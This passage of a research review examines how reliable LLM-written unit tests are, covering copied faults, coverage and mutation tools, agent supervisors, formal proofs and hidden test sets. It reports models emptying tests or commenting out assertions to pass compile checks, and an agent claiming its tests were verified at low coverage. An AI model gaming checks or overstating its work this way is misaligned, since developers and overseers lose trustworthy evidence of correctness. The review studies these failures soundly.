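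In *On the risk of coding before testing* (July 2026), Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis reported a similar experiment with five newer models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They collected faulty solutions to short Python problems and left out any that failed more than half of the reference tests. If a problem had several faulty solutions, they kept the one that failed the fewest tests, so many of the faults were subtle. The models then wrote tests from the description, the faulty program or both. To catch a fault, a test had to fail on the faulty program and pass on a correct one.

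Adding the faulty program to the description cut the detection rate by an average of 13.2 percentage points, with drops ranging from 9 to 18 points across models. With the program alone, the rate was 15.1 points lower than with the description alone. The description made almost no difference once the models could see the program, which suggests that they took their expected results from the program.

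The researchers also imitated a common way of using a coding assistant. They asked a model to write a program, inserted the faulty program as its answer, and asked for tests in the same conversation. These tests caught about 14% of the faults, compared with about 25% for tests that the model wrote in a new conversation from the description alone.

Line coverage hardly showed the difference. It averaged above 95% for all five models with the description alone, and adding the faulty program changed it by less than half a percentage point. Writing more tests didn't solve the problem. When the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 check and revise its tests, it ended up with 7,789 tests instead of 4,374, but still caught fewer faults than when it had only the description.

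The strongest evidence of copying comes from counting the tests that trigger a fault, whether or not they detect it. A test triggers a fault when its input makes the faulty and correct programs behave differently. Tests written from the description alone often triggered the fewest faults but detected the most. Models that saw the faulty program were therefore more likely to choose an input that triggered the fault and then assert the wrong result for it. Konstantinou and colleagues also think that poor oracles (the tests' expected results) explain the difference, although they didn't examine the oracles directly.

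These figures apply only when the program is wrong. The study has no comparison with correct programs, so it doesn't show that hiding the code is better overall. In the 2024 experiment, correct programs helped models write better tests. The study's problems are also all short and come with a description, which is rarely true of functions in a large project.

### Why copying matters more in long programs

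If a short function has a clear description, a model or a person can work out the expected result without reading the code. In a large project, many functions only pass data between other parts of the program, and nobody has written down what they should return. In the 240-project experiment, the researchers had also deleted most of the documentation, so the agents had to infer much of the intended behaviour from the code.

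Even with a full specification, the correct result may be hard to calculate. Suppose an online shop's final bill depends on a price function, a tax module, a currency converter and a table of delivery zones. To work out the bill independently, a tester has to apply the rules for all four. Running the program and copying its answer into the test is much quicker, but if a mistake in any of the four makes that answer wrong, the test will still pass.

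A longer program also has more faults that its tests can copy, and the tests take longer to review. Claude Code wrote an average of 255 assertions for a small project and 986 for a large one. If a reviewer needed one minute to compare each assertion with the specification, the review would take about 4 hours for the small project and about 16 for the large one. The actual difference would be greater, because a result that depends on several modules takes longer to check.

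Models may also rely more on the prompt when they don't know the software. In an experiment reported in *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests* (2026), researchers planted an assertion in the prompt and checked whether two models copied it into new tests. Both did so more often for SAP HANA, a commercial database whose code is private, than for MySQL, a well-known open-source one. The researchers think the models lacked prior knowledge of SAP HANA and so depended more on the prompt. If so, models are likely to copy faults when they write tests for a large private project, although both databases are large and the comparison doesn't measure the effect of size.

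Tests still have some value when their expected results are copied from the program's current behaviour. If 99% of that behaviour is correct, 99% of the results a model could copy are correct too, and the tests will fail when a later change breaks something. But they can't find faults that are already there, so Huang and colleagues expect model-written tests to work better for protecting mature code than for checking new code.

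### Removing the checks to make a test compile

A model may also weaken a test because that is the easiest way to pass an automatic check. *LLMs taking shortcuts in test generation* (Bekmyradov, Puetz and Bartz-Beielstein, 2026) reports this from an experiment in which four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote tests for one component of SAP HANA. If a test file didn't compile, a program sent the model the error message and asked for a corrected version, up to ten times.

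When GPT-5 saw only the source files, this raised the share of its test files that compiled from 27.0% to 87.3%. But over successive attempts, models increasingly deleted the body of a test or turned its assertions into comments, which don't run. One surviving test creates a list of 10, 20 and 30 and checks that the list contains those numbers. It compiles and passes but tests almost nothing about the database.

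*Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Generated Unit Tests* (Bekmyradov, 2026), the full account of the experiment, includes the repair prompt. The prompt requires only code that compiles and resolves the error, and has no instruction to keep the assertions. In an early trial with up to 20 attempts, most of the useful tests appeared within the first five attempts, and later attempts often produced empty or trivial tests. The study doesn't report how many tests the models emptied.

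The scores are consistent with tests that run code without checking it. The last column of the table estimates detection as before, by dividing mutation score by line coverage. The full human suite's scores are confidential, so the table uses a version that the researchers had cut from 2,323 test functions to 253. Header files are the C++ files that declare what other parts of the program provide.

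| Tests for the SAP HANA component | Line coverage | Mutation score | Estimated detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, reduced suite | 66.7% | 30.4% | 46% |
| GPT-5, source files only | 46.1% | 10.3% | 22% |
| GPT-5, source and header files | 60.9% | 25.1% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, source files only | 47.7% | 6.4% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, source and header files | 62.1% | 17.5% | 28% |

Giving both models the header files roughly doubled their estimated detection, so missing information was a large part of the problem. But some source files depended on so many headers that the text was too long for the models, and the researchers had to cut lines from the headers.

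On LevelDB, a smaller open-source database, all four models achieved a mutation score of 100% when given only the source files. Bekmyradov and colleagues conclude that the models had memorized LevelDB's tests and couldn't reason about unfamiliar code. But the SAP HANA component is more than three times as long as LevelDB and has more internal dependencies, so size or complexity could also explain the difference in scores.

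The perfect scores are also suspicious. One model, Qwen3-Coder, covered only 63.5% of LevelDB's lines, and a test can't catch a mutant in code it never runs. A perfect score is possible only if the other 36.5% contained no mutants or the researchers' tool didn't count them. The paper's example of memorization, a generated test that closely resembles a human one, is weak evidence too. In the full account, Bekmyradov uses the same pair to show how models rewrote existing tests when extending a test file. The prompt for that task contained human-written tests, so the resemblance may come from the prompt rather than from memorization.

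The models in this experiment date from 2025 and followed a fixed sequence of steps, whereas a current agent can open the header files it needs. In the 240-project experiment, the prompt forbade tests that assert nothing, and about 8% of Codex's tests were vacuous on both small and large projects. Current agents may therefore be less likely to leave their tests without assertions, at least when the instructions forbid it.

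## Which methods raise coverage on large code?

Several methods raise coverage or mutation scores on complex code, but most studies report only an average over everything they tested, which doesn't show whether a method helps more with large code than with small. For example, if a method raised coverage from 90% to 95% on small functions and from 40% to 45% on large ones, the gap would still be 50 points. Two studies suggest that the gap can shrink, but both used older models on single functions.

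### Showing the model less code

One method deletes the code that existing tests already cover and shows the model only what it needs to cover the rest. Xu, Liu and Kong (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Test Generation by Eliminating Covered Code*, tried this on 123 Python methods from nine open-source projects. (This is not the Xu who led the CLOVER study.) The methods were all at least 50 lines long, with a complexity above 10. The process has five steps:

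1. The model receives the method, the code it uses from the same file and short summaries of the code it uses from elsewhere in the project. It then writes tests.
2. The tool runs the tests on the original file and lists the lines they missed. If they covered nothing new, it reports the missed lines and any errors to the model and asks again, within a limit of five rounds.
3. For each missed line, the tool searches backwards and forwards through the program's graph and marks every statement that can run on the same path.
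4. It deletes the unmarked statements and repairs the syntax. For example, if the code under an "if" is gone, the "else" becomes an "if not".
5. The model receives the shorter version in a new conversation, and the process repeats until the tests cover every line or the model stops making progress.

In one 50-line function with nested conditions, the first tests missed four lines. The tool cut the function to 20 lines, and the next tests covered two of the four. It then cut the original function to 15 lines to target the remaining two. Each cut starts from the original, so a bad cut can't affect later ones.

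With GPT-4o, this method covered an average of 42.2% of lines, compared with 25.0% to 32.7% for three other model-based tools. (The paper's figures for the nine projects average 44.2%, so the 42.2% may be a typo.) The other tools might have done better in their original form, because the researchers rebuilt one from its published description and adapted two from Java to Python. Only 37.7% of the method's tests passed, so it helps a model reach code more than it helps the model write correct tests.

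Xu and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, on five of the projects.

| Version | Average line coverage |
|---|---|
| Full method | 45.5% |
| No summaries of code from elsewhere | 41.6% |
| No elimination | 30.4% |
| Only one attempt at each version of the code | 16.2% |

Elimination raised coverage by about 15 points. This is better evidence on length than most comparisons in earlier sections, because both versions had to cover the same lines of the same methods. But elimination also removes branches and clears the conversation, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects from that of length. A 50-line function is short for GPT-4o, so having fewer branches to consider probably helps the model more than having less text to read.

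Elimination can also remove code only if that code is on a separate path from the missed lines. In the price function from the first section, the three "if" statements come one after another, so every line can run on the way to the express charge and the tool would delete nothing. It would delete little inside a loop, where almost any statement can run in one repetition before any other runs in a later one. It should work best on nested conditions and long chains of alternatives.

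The experiment used only complex methods, so the results can't show whether elimination narrows the gap between simple and complex code. It probably does, since a short function has little code to delete.

HITS, one of the three rival tools, has the model split the method into pieces, summarize each and write tests for one piece at a time. Xu and colleagues object that the model may lose information that connects the pieces, or invent code that isn't in the program. HITS covered fewer lines than elimination in all nine projects. However, Xu and colleagues' version of HITS received error messages but no coverage reports, which could explain much of the difference. On the five projects in the table, HITS averaged roughly 30% coverage, about the same as the new method without elimination.

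### Telling the model what its tests missed

A simpler approach leaves the code unchanged and shows the model which lines the tests miss. *CoverUp* (Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger, 2024) measures the coverage of a Python project's tests and splits the poorly covered files into short segments, usually one function each. It gives the model a segment with the uncovered lines numbered and prompts it to write tests that run them. The model can also look up the definition of any name in the code. If the new tests fail or don't raise coverage, CoverUp describes the problem and prompts the model for a better version. Nearly 40% of the successful tests came from these follow-up prompts.

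With GPT-4o, CoverUp covered 80% of the lines and branches in the median module (a single Python file), compared with 47% for CodaMosa. CodaMosa is an older tool that alters tests at random and queries a language model when it stops making progress. Across all the code, the gap was much smaller, at 60% to 45%. Large modules count for more in the second comparison, so CoverUp may have helped less with them. A few modules with very low coverage could also explain the smaller gap.

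Panta, a tool for Java, tells the model which path to take as well as which lines it missed. Gu, Nashid and Mesbah (2025), in *LLM Test Generation via Iterative Hybrid Program Analysis*, built it on the linearly independent paths that Watson and McCabe recommend testing. Panta lists as many paths for each method as its cyclomatic complexity and gives each path a score:

$$\text{score} = \text{missed statements on the path} + \text{missed branches on the path}$$

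In each round, Panta gives the model two paths per method: the path with the highest score and the path Panta has tried least often. Every condition on these paths is marked true or false. Panta stops trying a path after a fixed number of failures, because it may be impossible to execute. The number of rounds can be as high as the complexity of the most complex method, so complicated classes can get more attempts.

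One method of complexity 5 reads a text pattern character by character. GPT-4o's first tests for it included no input that left the final condition false. An empty pattern or a single exclamation mark does this. The exclamation mark also covers another branch that a different model had missed, so its path has a score of 5, compared with 2 for the empty pattern.

On complex Java classes, Panta achieved 26% higher line coverage and 23% higher branch coverage than the best earlier tool. Extra rounds for complex code should help reduce the drop in coverage as code grows, but these averages don't show whether they did.

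Panta would still miss the swapped discounts in the price function, because it uses paths to reach uncovered code, not to test every combination of decisions. The all-true and all-false orders already cover every line and branch, so every path has a score of zero and Panta stops.

Zhou and colleagues raised coverage by having a model explain in plain language what triggers each branch, as described in the second section. With GPT-3.5, the explanations multiplied coverage by 1.09 to 1.26, with larger gains for methods with a complexity above 9. For methods with a complexity of 11 to 14, the reported gain was as high as 1.6 times, which doesn't fit the stated range.

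These ratios suggest that the hints flatten the decline somewhat, but the ratios make the effect look larger than it is. If coverage without hints were 80% for simple methods and 20% for complex ones, multiplying by 1.09 and 1.6 would give 87% and 32%, so the gap would shrink only from 60 points to 55.

### Using surviving mutants as feedback

Coverage feedback stops being useful once the tests run every line, even if they check very little. For one short function, a model's tests covered every line and branch but caught only 4% of the mutants. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces MutGen, a tool that gives the model a list of the mutants its tests missed.

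For example, a function that checks dates should accept 1 April. One mutant changes "day is less than 1" to "day is at most 1", so it wrongly rejects that date. Models usually tested day 0, which both versions reject, and days well inside the month, which both accept. A model that can see the changed line can more easily work out that it needs to test the first day of the month.

The researchers used Llama 3.3, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, on two sets of Java functions. The simpler set has an average complexity of 4.9, and the other, taken from LeetCode puzzles, averages 7.9. EvoSuite is the conventional search-based tool from the second section.

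| Method | Mutation score, simpler functions | More complex functions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoSuite | 69.5% | 58.9% | 10.6 points |
| Plain prompt | 77.9% | 69.9% | 8.0 points |
| MutGen | 89.5% | 89.1% | 0.4 points |

MutGen almost eliminated the drop. Line coverage did not decline and was above 95% for every method on both sets. Of the methods in this section, mutation feedback has the clearest evidence of flattening the decline. But both sets contain only small functions, and they differ in more than complexity. MutGen is also given the mutants it is scored on, an advantage it wouldn't have against real bugs.

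More seriously, MutGen's repair step can make a correct test wrong. If a test expects one value and the program returns another, MutGen prompts the model to replace the expected value with the program's. In the version of the price function with swapped discounts, a correct test would expect an ordinary member's order to cost 90 and would fail. The repair step would change the 90 to 80, so the test would pass on the faulty program and fail once the fault was fixed. MutGen is therefore suited to catching future mistakes in a program that already works.

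Coding agents can make their own mutants, but they rarely do. In TestSuiteBench, Egashira and colleagues found signs that Claude Opus 5 did so for 33 of the 165 applications, Gemini 3.8 Flash for 12 and GPT-5.6 Sol for none. The agents had only a specification, so they first had to write a program to alter. There were signs that Opus wrote one for 149 applications and Sol for four. Opus also had the highest mutation score, but these practices alone don't explain the ranking, because Sol scored higher than DeepSeek V4 Flash, which wrote programs and made mutants more often than Sol did.

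### Keeping an agent at work

A coding agent can measure coverage and try again without any special tool, but it may stop too soon. When researchers asked Google's Gemini CLI to maximize coverage of a Java class that reads command-line options, it reported that it had generated and verified the tests. When they asked for the coverage figures, it gave about 42% for lines and 31% for branches.

Gu, Nashid and Mesbah (2026), in *SCATE*, built an automatic supervisor to replace the person who would otherwise tell the agent to continue. After each round, the supervisor looks at the current coverage and at the class's length, complexity and links to other code. It then either asks for more tests, offers the agent a program-analysis tool or ends the session. It learns from experience which choice pays best, using this reward for a successful round:

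$$\text{reward} = g \times \bigl(1 + \ln(1 + c)\bigr) - \text{cost}$$

Here g is the share of the remaining gap in coverage that the round closed, c is the number of decision points and method entries it newly covered, and the cost is in dollars. Raising coverage from 90% to 95% gives a g of 0.5, the same as raising it from 0% to 50%. Covering 20 new decision points multiplies the gain by about 4. A round that achieves nothing loses its cost plus a penalty of 0.5, while stopping earns zero, so the supervisor stops when it predicts a negative reward from more rounds.

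The supervisor raised Gemini CLI's line coverage by 32.3% and its branch coverage by 30.9%, but raised Claude Code's by only 6.0% and 5.9%. An agent that already works thoroughly gains less from being told to continue. The reward favours progress on complex classes, so the supervisor might narrow the gap between simple and complex code, but the average gains don't show whether it does.

Better instructions are a cheaper option. After studying how Codex's runs went wrong, Pasternak and colleagues wrote a prompt that addresses each weakness. It tells the agent to:

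- list every source file and public entry point before choosing what to test;
- find inputs that really reach the intended code, instead of switching to an easier test;
- work out expected results from the documented behaviour or an independent calculation, and never change one only to match the program's output;
- measure coverage once the tests pass, and add tests for important gaps.

They ran the new prompt once on 41 projects and compared the results with the average of three runs with the original prompt. The table adds the detection estimate from earlier sections, mutation score divided by line coverage.

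| Measure | Original prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Line coverage | 92.2% | 96.4% |
| Mutation score | 70.0% | 73.6% |
| Estimated detection | 75.9% | 76.3% |
| Overlap between tests | 18.0% | 20.8% |

The prompt more than halved the share of lines that the tests never ran, from 7.8% to 3.6%. Estimated detection barely changed, so the tests ran more of the code but were no better at detecting faults in the code they ran. We can't tell from mutation scores whether the advice about expected results worked, because a test still catches mutants when its expected result is wrong and was copied from the program's output.

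Pasternak and colleagues don't give these results by project size. By the earlier estimate, about half of Codex's decline on large projects came from code that its tests never ran, and the prompt could plausibly reduce that half. The other half came from faulty code that the tests ran but whose faults they didn't detect, and there is little sign that the prompt helps with those. Even a prompt that changes an agent's habits may not improve its results. In *SlopCodeBench*, asking for cleaner code didn't make more of the programs correct.

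### Newer models and smaller requests

Specialized tools can become outdated as models improve. *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, 2026) compares four of them with a plain prompt on six complete Java projects, containing 393 classes and 3,657 methods. The plain prompt shows the model a whole class and asks for tests that fully cover one of its methods. The model then gets up to five chances to fix errors. Among the tools, SymPrompt lists the paths through a method and asks for a test of each, while TestSpark adds the code of any parent class to the prompt. The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini.

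| Method | Line coverage | Branch coverage | Mutation score | Model requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, one method at a time | 50.0% | 35.3% | 33.8% | 11,718 |
| HITS | 42.4% | 29.5% | 28.0% | 23,865 |
| SymPrompt | 41.0% | 27.2% | 28.4% | 8,413 |
| CoverUp | 38.9% | 25.1% | 26.3% | 12,264 |
| TestSpark | 23.7% | 16.5% | 13.9% | 7,963 |
| Plain prompt, whole class at once | 33.5% | 21.1% | 22.1% | 1,510 |

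The plain prompt beat all four tools on every measure of test quality when it asked for tests of one method at a time. It also had the highest line coverage with DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3. Konstantinou and colleagues conclude that the tools offer little or no advantage with newer models, and suggest that the tools looked better in earlier studies because they were compared with weak prompts.

The result for branch coverage is less clear. These totals give large projects more weight, and much of the plain prompt's lead comes from one project, Event-ruler, where it covered 32% of branches and the tools covered only 5% to 10%. If every project counts equally, HITS leads the plain prompt by about 43% to 38%. The researchers also ran a Java version of CoverUp, originally a Python tool. They didn't test covered-code elimination or Panta, so those methods might still help.

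Both plain prompts show the model the same class, so the length of the code can't explain why asking for one method at a time raised line coverage by 16 points. The model wrote 12,158 tests when asked about each method separately, but only 3,232 when asked to cover the whole class at once, and a similar share passed. Models seem to write too few tests for a large job, just as agents do for large projects.

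Splitting the job should therefore help more with large classes than with small ones, although the study doesn't break its results down by size. To save requests, the researchers also tried asking for tests for the whole class first, and then only for methods that still had uncovered branches. This covered 52.3% of lines with 10,548 requests, which was slightly higher coverage with fewer requests than asking for tests for every method separately.

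### More reasoning and pooled test suites

Current agents also write stronger tests when they spend more effort on each application. In TestSuiteBench, higher reasoning effort raised GPT-5.6 Sol's mutation score by roughly 6 points each time the cost doubled. GPT-6 Astra at its default effort scored higher than Sol at its highest and cost slightly less, at $2.18 per application. These averages don't show whether extra effort helps more with long specifications than with short ones.

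The choice of agent seems to matter more for how much scores fall as code gets larger. In both TestSuiteBench and the 240-project experiment, Claude Opus 5's scores fell less with size than Sol's. Opus also took longer and cost more in both studies, so its advantage may come partly from extra work and not only from a better model.

Combining test suites from different agents helps less. When Egashira and colleagues pooled the suites from Opus, Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the score was only 5 points higher than for Opus alone. Sol and Gemini each caught more than 200 mutants that the other two agents missed, but most of the mutants Opus missed were caught by neither Sol nor Gemini. Running all three cost about $13 per application, roughly a quarter more than Opus alone.

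## Can software built without human review be trusted on its own tests?

When nobody reads the code, a passing test suite may be the only evidence that a program works. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the program was to have faults in the first place and how many of them the tests would catch. If an agent wrote both the program and the tests, a pass is usually much weaker evidence than one would expect from the coverage figures. Agents have done better on large software when the correct answers came from an outside source, such as an older program or tests that people had already written.

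### What a passing suite tells you

Suppose that a program has a fault with probability p, and that its tests catch the fault with probability m. The program can pass in two ways. Either it has no fault, which has probability 1 − p, or it has a fault that the tests miss, which has probability p(1 − m). These add up to 1 − pm, so the chance that a passing program is faulty is

$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{all tests pass}) = \frac{p(1-m)}{1-pm}$$

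For example, suppose half of 1,000 programs are faulty (p = 0.5) and the tests catch 55% of the faulty ones (m = 0.55), roughly Claude Opus 5's mutation score in TestSuiteBench. The tests catch 275 of the 500 faulty programs. The other 225 pass, along with the 500 correct ones, so 225 of the 725 passing programs, or 31%, are faulty. If p is 0.8 and m is 0.38, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's score, 71% of the passing programs are faulty.

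| Chance that the tests catch a fault | Passing programs with a fault, if half were faulty at first | If four fifths were faulty at first |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 80% |
| 38% | 38% | 71% |
| 55% | 31% | 64% |
| 90% | 9% | 29% |
| 99% | 1% | 4% |

All these inputs are illustrative. The values of p are invented, and TestSuiteBench's mutants are deliberately hard to catch, so the same tests may catch a larger share of ordinary bugs. The table describes programs that pass on the first run. If an agent instead repaired every fault its tests found and added no new ones, all 1,000 programs in the example would eventually pass, and 225 (22.5%) would still be faulty.

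The formula allows at most one fault per program, which is unrealistic for long programs. An earlier section assumed, for illustration, that Codex makes one error per 1,000 lines and that its tests miss 16% of its errors in small projects and 45% in large ones. After testing and repair, a 500-line program would have an average of 0.08 errors left and a 7,000-line program 3.15. If errors are independent and an average of f remain, then

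$$P(\text{at least one error left}) = 1 - e^{-f}$$

which is 8% for the short program and 96% for the long one. If the tests for the long program also missed only 16% of errors, the figure would still be 67%. A long program is therefore much more likely to have a hidden fault even if test quality doesn't decline with size, and weaker tests increase the risk further.

A mutation score can serve as the detection rate only if mutants resemble real faults, and Egashira and colleagues acknowledge that the mutants in TestSuiteBench may not.

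The calculation also assumes that tests never fail on a correct program. In TestSuiteBench, 3.9% of Opus's tests failed on correct programs, so a suite of 600 would contain about 23 false alarms. For each failure, the agent has to decide whether the program or the test is wrong. If it changes a correct program to satisfy a wrong test, it creates a fault, and that test will fail if the fault is later fixed.

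Finally, the calculation assumes that mistakes in the tests are unrelated to mistakes in the program. An agent that misreads a requirement will probably get both wrong in the same way. Suppose half of all faults come from such misreadings and the tests catch none of those faults. In the first example, m would fall from 0.55 to 0.275, and the share of passing programs with a fault would rise from 31% to 42%.

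Different models miss many of the same faults. The combined test suites of Opus, Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash caught 59% of mutants, but would have caught about 82% if the models had missed mutants independently.

### Do coverage and mutation scores predict real bugs?

Developers don't know m for their own programs, so they often rely on coverage or mutation score instead. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, checked whether these scores predict how well tests detect real bugs. (This Zhao led neither SpecBench nor the study of arithmetic chains.) They used 318 Java methods from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs with the faulty and repaired versions of each method.

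Eleven models wrote 8,268 test suites, half from the repaired code and half from the faulty code. A suite detected a bug if at least one test passed on the repaired method and failed on the faulty one. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the share of bugs detected.

| Code the models saw | Comparison | Branch coverage | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired | Between models | 0.86 | 0.86 |
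| Repaired | Suites from all models, mixed together | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Repaired | Suites from the same model | usually below 0.2 | below 0.4 |
| Faulty | Any of these | below 0.4 | not applicable |

Models whose tests cover more branches on average also tend to write tests that catch more bugs. This comparison has only 13 data points (two of the models ran both with and without reasoning), but the correlation was just as strong when every suite had ten tests. Coverage and mutation score are therefore reasonable ways to choose between models when the code is correct. They are much less useful for judging whether a particular suite from a chosen model is good enough.

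Software that nobody has reviewed belongs in the bottom row, because it may already be faulty. Mutation testing doesn't apply, since it requires tests that pass on the existing program and so discards the tests that expose its bugs. Coverage still applies but predicts little. In one example, a method should treat two texts as equal if they contain the same characters, even if Java stores them as different types. The faulty version returns "not equal" when the types differ. A model that saw this version wrote a test asserting that "abc" in one type is not equal to "abc" in the other. The test runs the faulty line and passes, and it would fail if someone fixed the bug.

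Zhao and colleagues also found that suites with more tests were barely better at detecting bugs. This is compatible with the evidence that agents write too few tests for whole projects, because each suite in this study tested a single method, and the models may have written more tests for methods that needed more.

Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) came closer to unreviewed software in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, where models wrote both the programs and the tests. Five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote 233,300 solutions to short programming tasks, half of them from deliberately ambiguous or incomplete descriptions, and 73,785 of the solutions were faulty. The researchers discarded those that failed more than a quarter of the available tests, then kept the one with the hardest fault to trigger for each model and task, which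 left 6,066 programs.

They then picked model-written tests at random, keeping each one that raised the chosen score, until the score matched that of the whole pool. As in the experiments described earlier, a test can trigger a fault without detecting it. The table shows results averaged over all combinations of model and task set.

| Score that the tests maximized | Faults triggered | Faults detected |
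|---|---|---|
| Line coverage | 32.9% | 1.4% |
| Branch coverage | 38.9% | 2.0% |
| Mutation score | 32.2% | 1.8% |

The tests detected only about one in twenty of the faults they triggered. The researchers discarded more than half of the faulty programs as too easy, so the overall detection rates don't apply to typical model-written programs. This selection favored faults that tests rarely trigger, but that doesn't directly explain why the tests missed so many of the faults they did trigger. They missed them mainly because their expected results were wrong, and the faulty code probably misled the models that wrote those results.

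If m were 2% and half of all programs were faulty to begin with, passing the tests would lower a program's chance of being faulty only from 50% to 49.5%.

Hiding the code from the models helped somewhat. The researchers took inputs they knew would trigger a fault and had the models work out new expected results from the task description alone. For tests chosen by mutation score, average detection rose from 1.8% to 8.5%, and the best result for any model and task set was 28.6%. For those chosen by line or branch coverage, detection didn't change. Hamidi and colleagues write that they expected this because only the assertions had changed. That explanation is unconvincing, because assertions determine whether a test detects a fault, and they were also the only change in the suites that improved.

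Tests can also score high while missing specific kinds of input. For example, a check might reject any text that is empty or missing ("null" in Java). One test with an empty text and one with an ordinary text give full branch coverage of this check without using null. In the complex functions that Shi and colleagues studied, working tests included null in 34.8% of the places where it applied, empty inputs in 38.8% and negative numbers in 23.8%. They included each of "true" and "false" about 93% of the time.

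Mutation tools also have gaps. PIT, a standard tool for Java, made mutants for only 1.4% of the statements that deliberately raise an error, so they barely affect its score. When the researchers removed these statements directly, the tests detected the change 47.5% of the time. The researchers didn't use real bugs, so their results show what a good score can miss, but not how many bugs get through as a result.

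### A compiler with strong outside tests

Agents can build very large programs when good tests already exist. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 100,000-line compiler in two weeks for just under $20,000. It can compile the Linux kernel and has a 99% pass rate on most compiler test suites. (The SpecBench researchers, who examined the same compiler, give its length as 186,000 lines, perhaps because the agents continued to work on it.)

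Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, spent most of his effort on tests and the tools around the agents. Most of the tests came from outside the project, including established compiler test suites and real programs, such as the database SQLite, that the compiler had to build.

The Linux kernel was harder, because compiling it is one huge task. All 16 agents ran into the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this with GCC, a long-established compiler:

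1. GCC compiles a random selection of most of the kernel's files, and the new compiler compiles the rest.
2. If the resulting kernel works, the new compiler handled its share correctly.
3. If the kernel fails, GCC takes over some of those files to narrow down where the fault is.
4. Different agents work on different files, so they find and fix different bugs.

Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, so the agents also had to search for faulty combinations.

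Even with GCC to supply correct results, new features often broke old ones late in the project, and the compiler still couldn't build every program. SpecBench's held-out tests later showed that it accepted many invalid programs. A new kind of software has no equivalent of GCC to check against. Carlini warns that passing tests can tempt developers to believe an agent has finished its work, although it usually hasn't.

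Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler system, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to Willison (2026). That is a good sign for the compiler, but because it comes from a human review, it doesn't show whether the compiler could be trusted on its own tests alone.

### More code with less human review

Results from a mid-sized software company are also encouraging. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers there. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged code changes per engineer. By April 2026, that number had risen by a factor of 2.09, and about 90% of changes were labeled as AI-written. The share of changes that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Reversals per developer rose by an estimated factor of 1.4, but total changes per developer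 rose by a factor of 1.8.

These figures are good evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse as the codebase grew from about 4 million to 6.5 million lines. They are weaker evidence that the code is correct, because developers reverse a change only if someone notices a problem. He and colleagues caution that their measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain.

Humans also still reviewed most of the changes, although less often and less thoroughly than before.

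| Share of changes with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company's experience therefore shows that output can grow quickly with less human review, but not that software is safe without any. Starting to use AI raised developers' output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

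Review varies widely elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source code from 224 organizations that work on AI. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI. The rate for AI-written changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. That gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. For "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

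### Proofs instead of tests

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, whereas tests check only some of them. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. A computer checks the proofs, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote them. Such proofs used to take experts years, which made them impractical for most software. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

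The proofs build on fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. A fuzz test can miss an input that causes a crash, but a proof can show that no such input exists. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that 239 of these tests will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. They apply to inputs under 64 megabytes and to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

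Within those limits, coverage no longer matters, because the proof accounts for every path the program can take. But the proofs don't show that the libraries return correct results. The price function with the swapped discounts never crashes, so it could pass a proof of this kind and still charge an ordinary member 80 instead of 90. A developer could add an assertion that a member pays 90, and the proof would fail on the faulty function. Somebody first has to know that 90 is the right price, though, so proofs need an oracle too.

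The proofs also don't cover library code that the test programs never call, larger inputs, or hardware that behaves differently from the proofs' model of it. The libraries were established ones for which people had already written fuzz tests, so the proofs don't show whether an agent could do the same for a large program it has just written.

### What developers can do

The most direct safeguard is a set of tests that the agent never sees. Suppose that a developer draws n cases at random from the program's real use and all of them pass. With 95% confidence, the program then fails on fewer than about 3/n of such cases, because a program that failed on 3/n of them would pass all n only about 5% of the time:

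$$\left(1 - \frac{3}{n}\right)^n \approx e^{-3} \approx 5\%$$

If 300 cases pass, the failure rate is probably below 1%. This limit doesn't depend on the program's length, and the developer doesn't need to know p or m. But every case needs a correct expected result, and the limit is little guide to how the program handles rare inputs or deliberate attacks. The cases also have to stay hidden from the agent, since agents in SpecBench passed nearly all the visible tests and still failed many of the held-out ones. If the agent uses the failures to improve the program, the developer needs new cases for the next check.

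New software has no record of real use, so its tests have to come from the specification. Writing them before the code exists prevents them from copying its faults, and this clearly helped in the experiment by Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis. It isn't enough, though. The agents in TestSuiteBench never saw the code either, and even the best missed almost half of the mutants.

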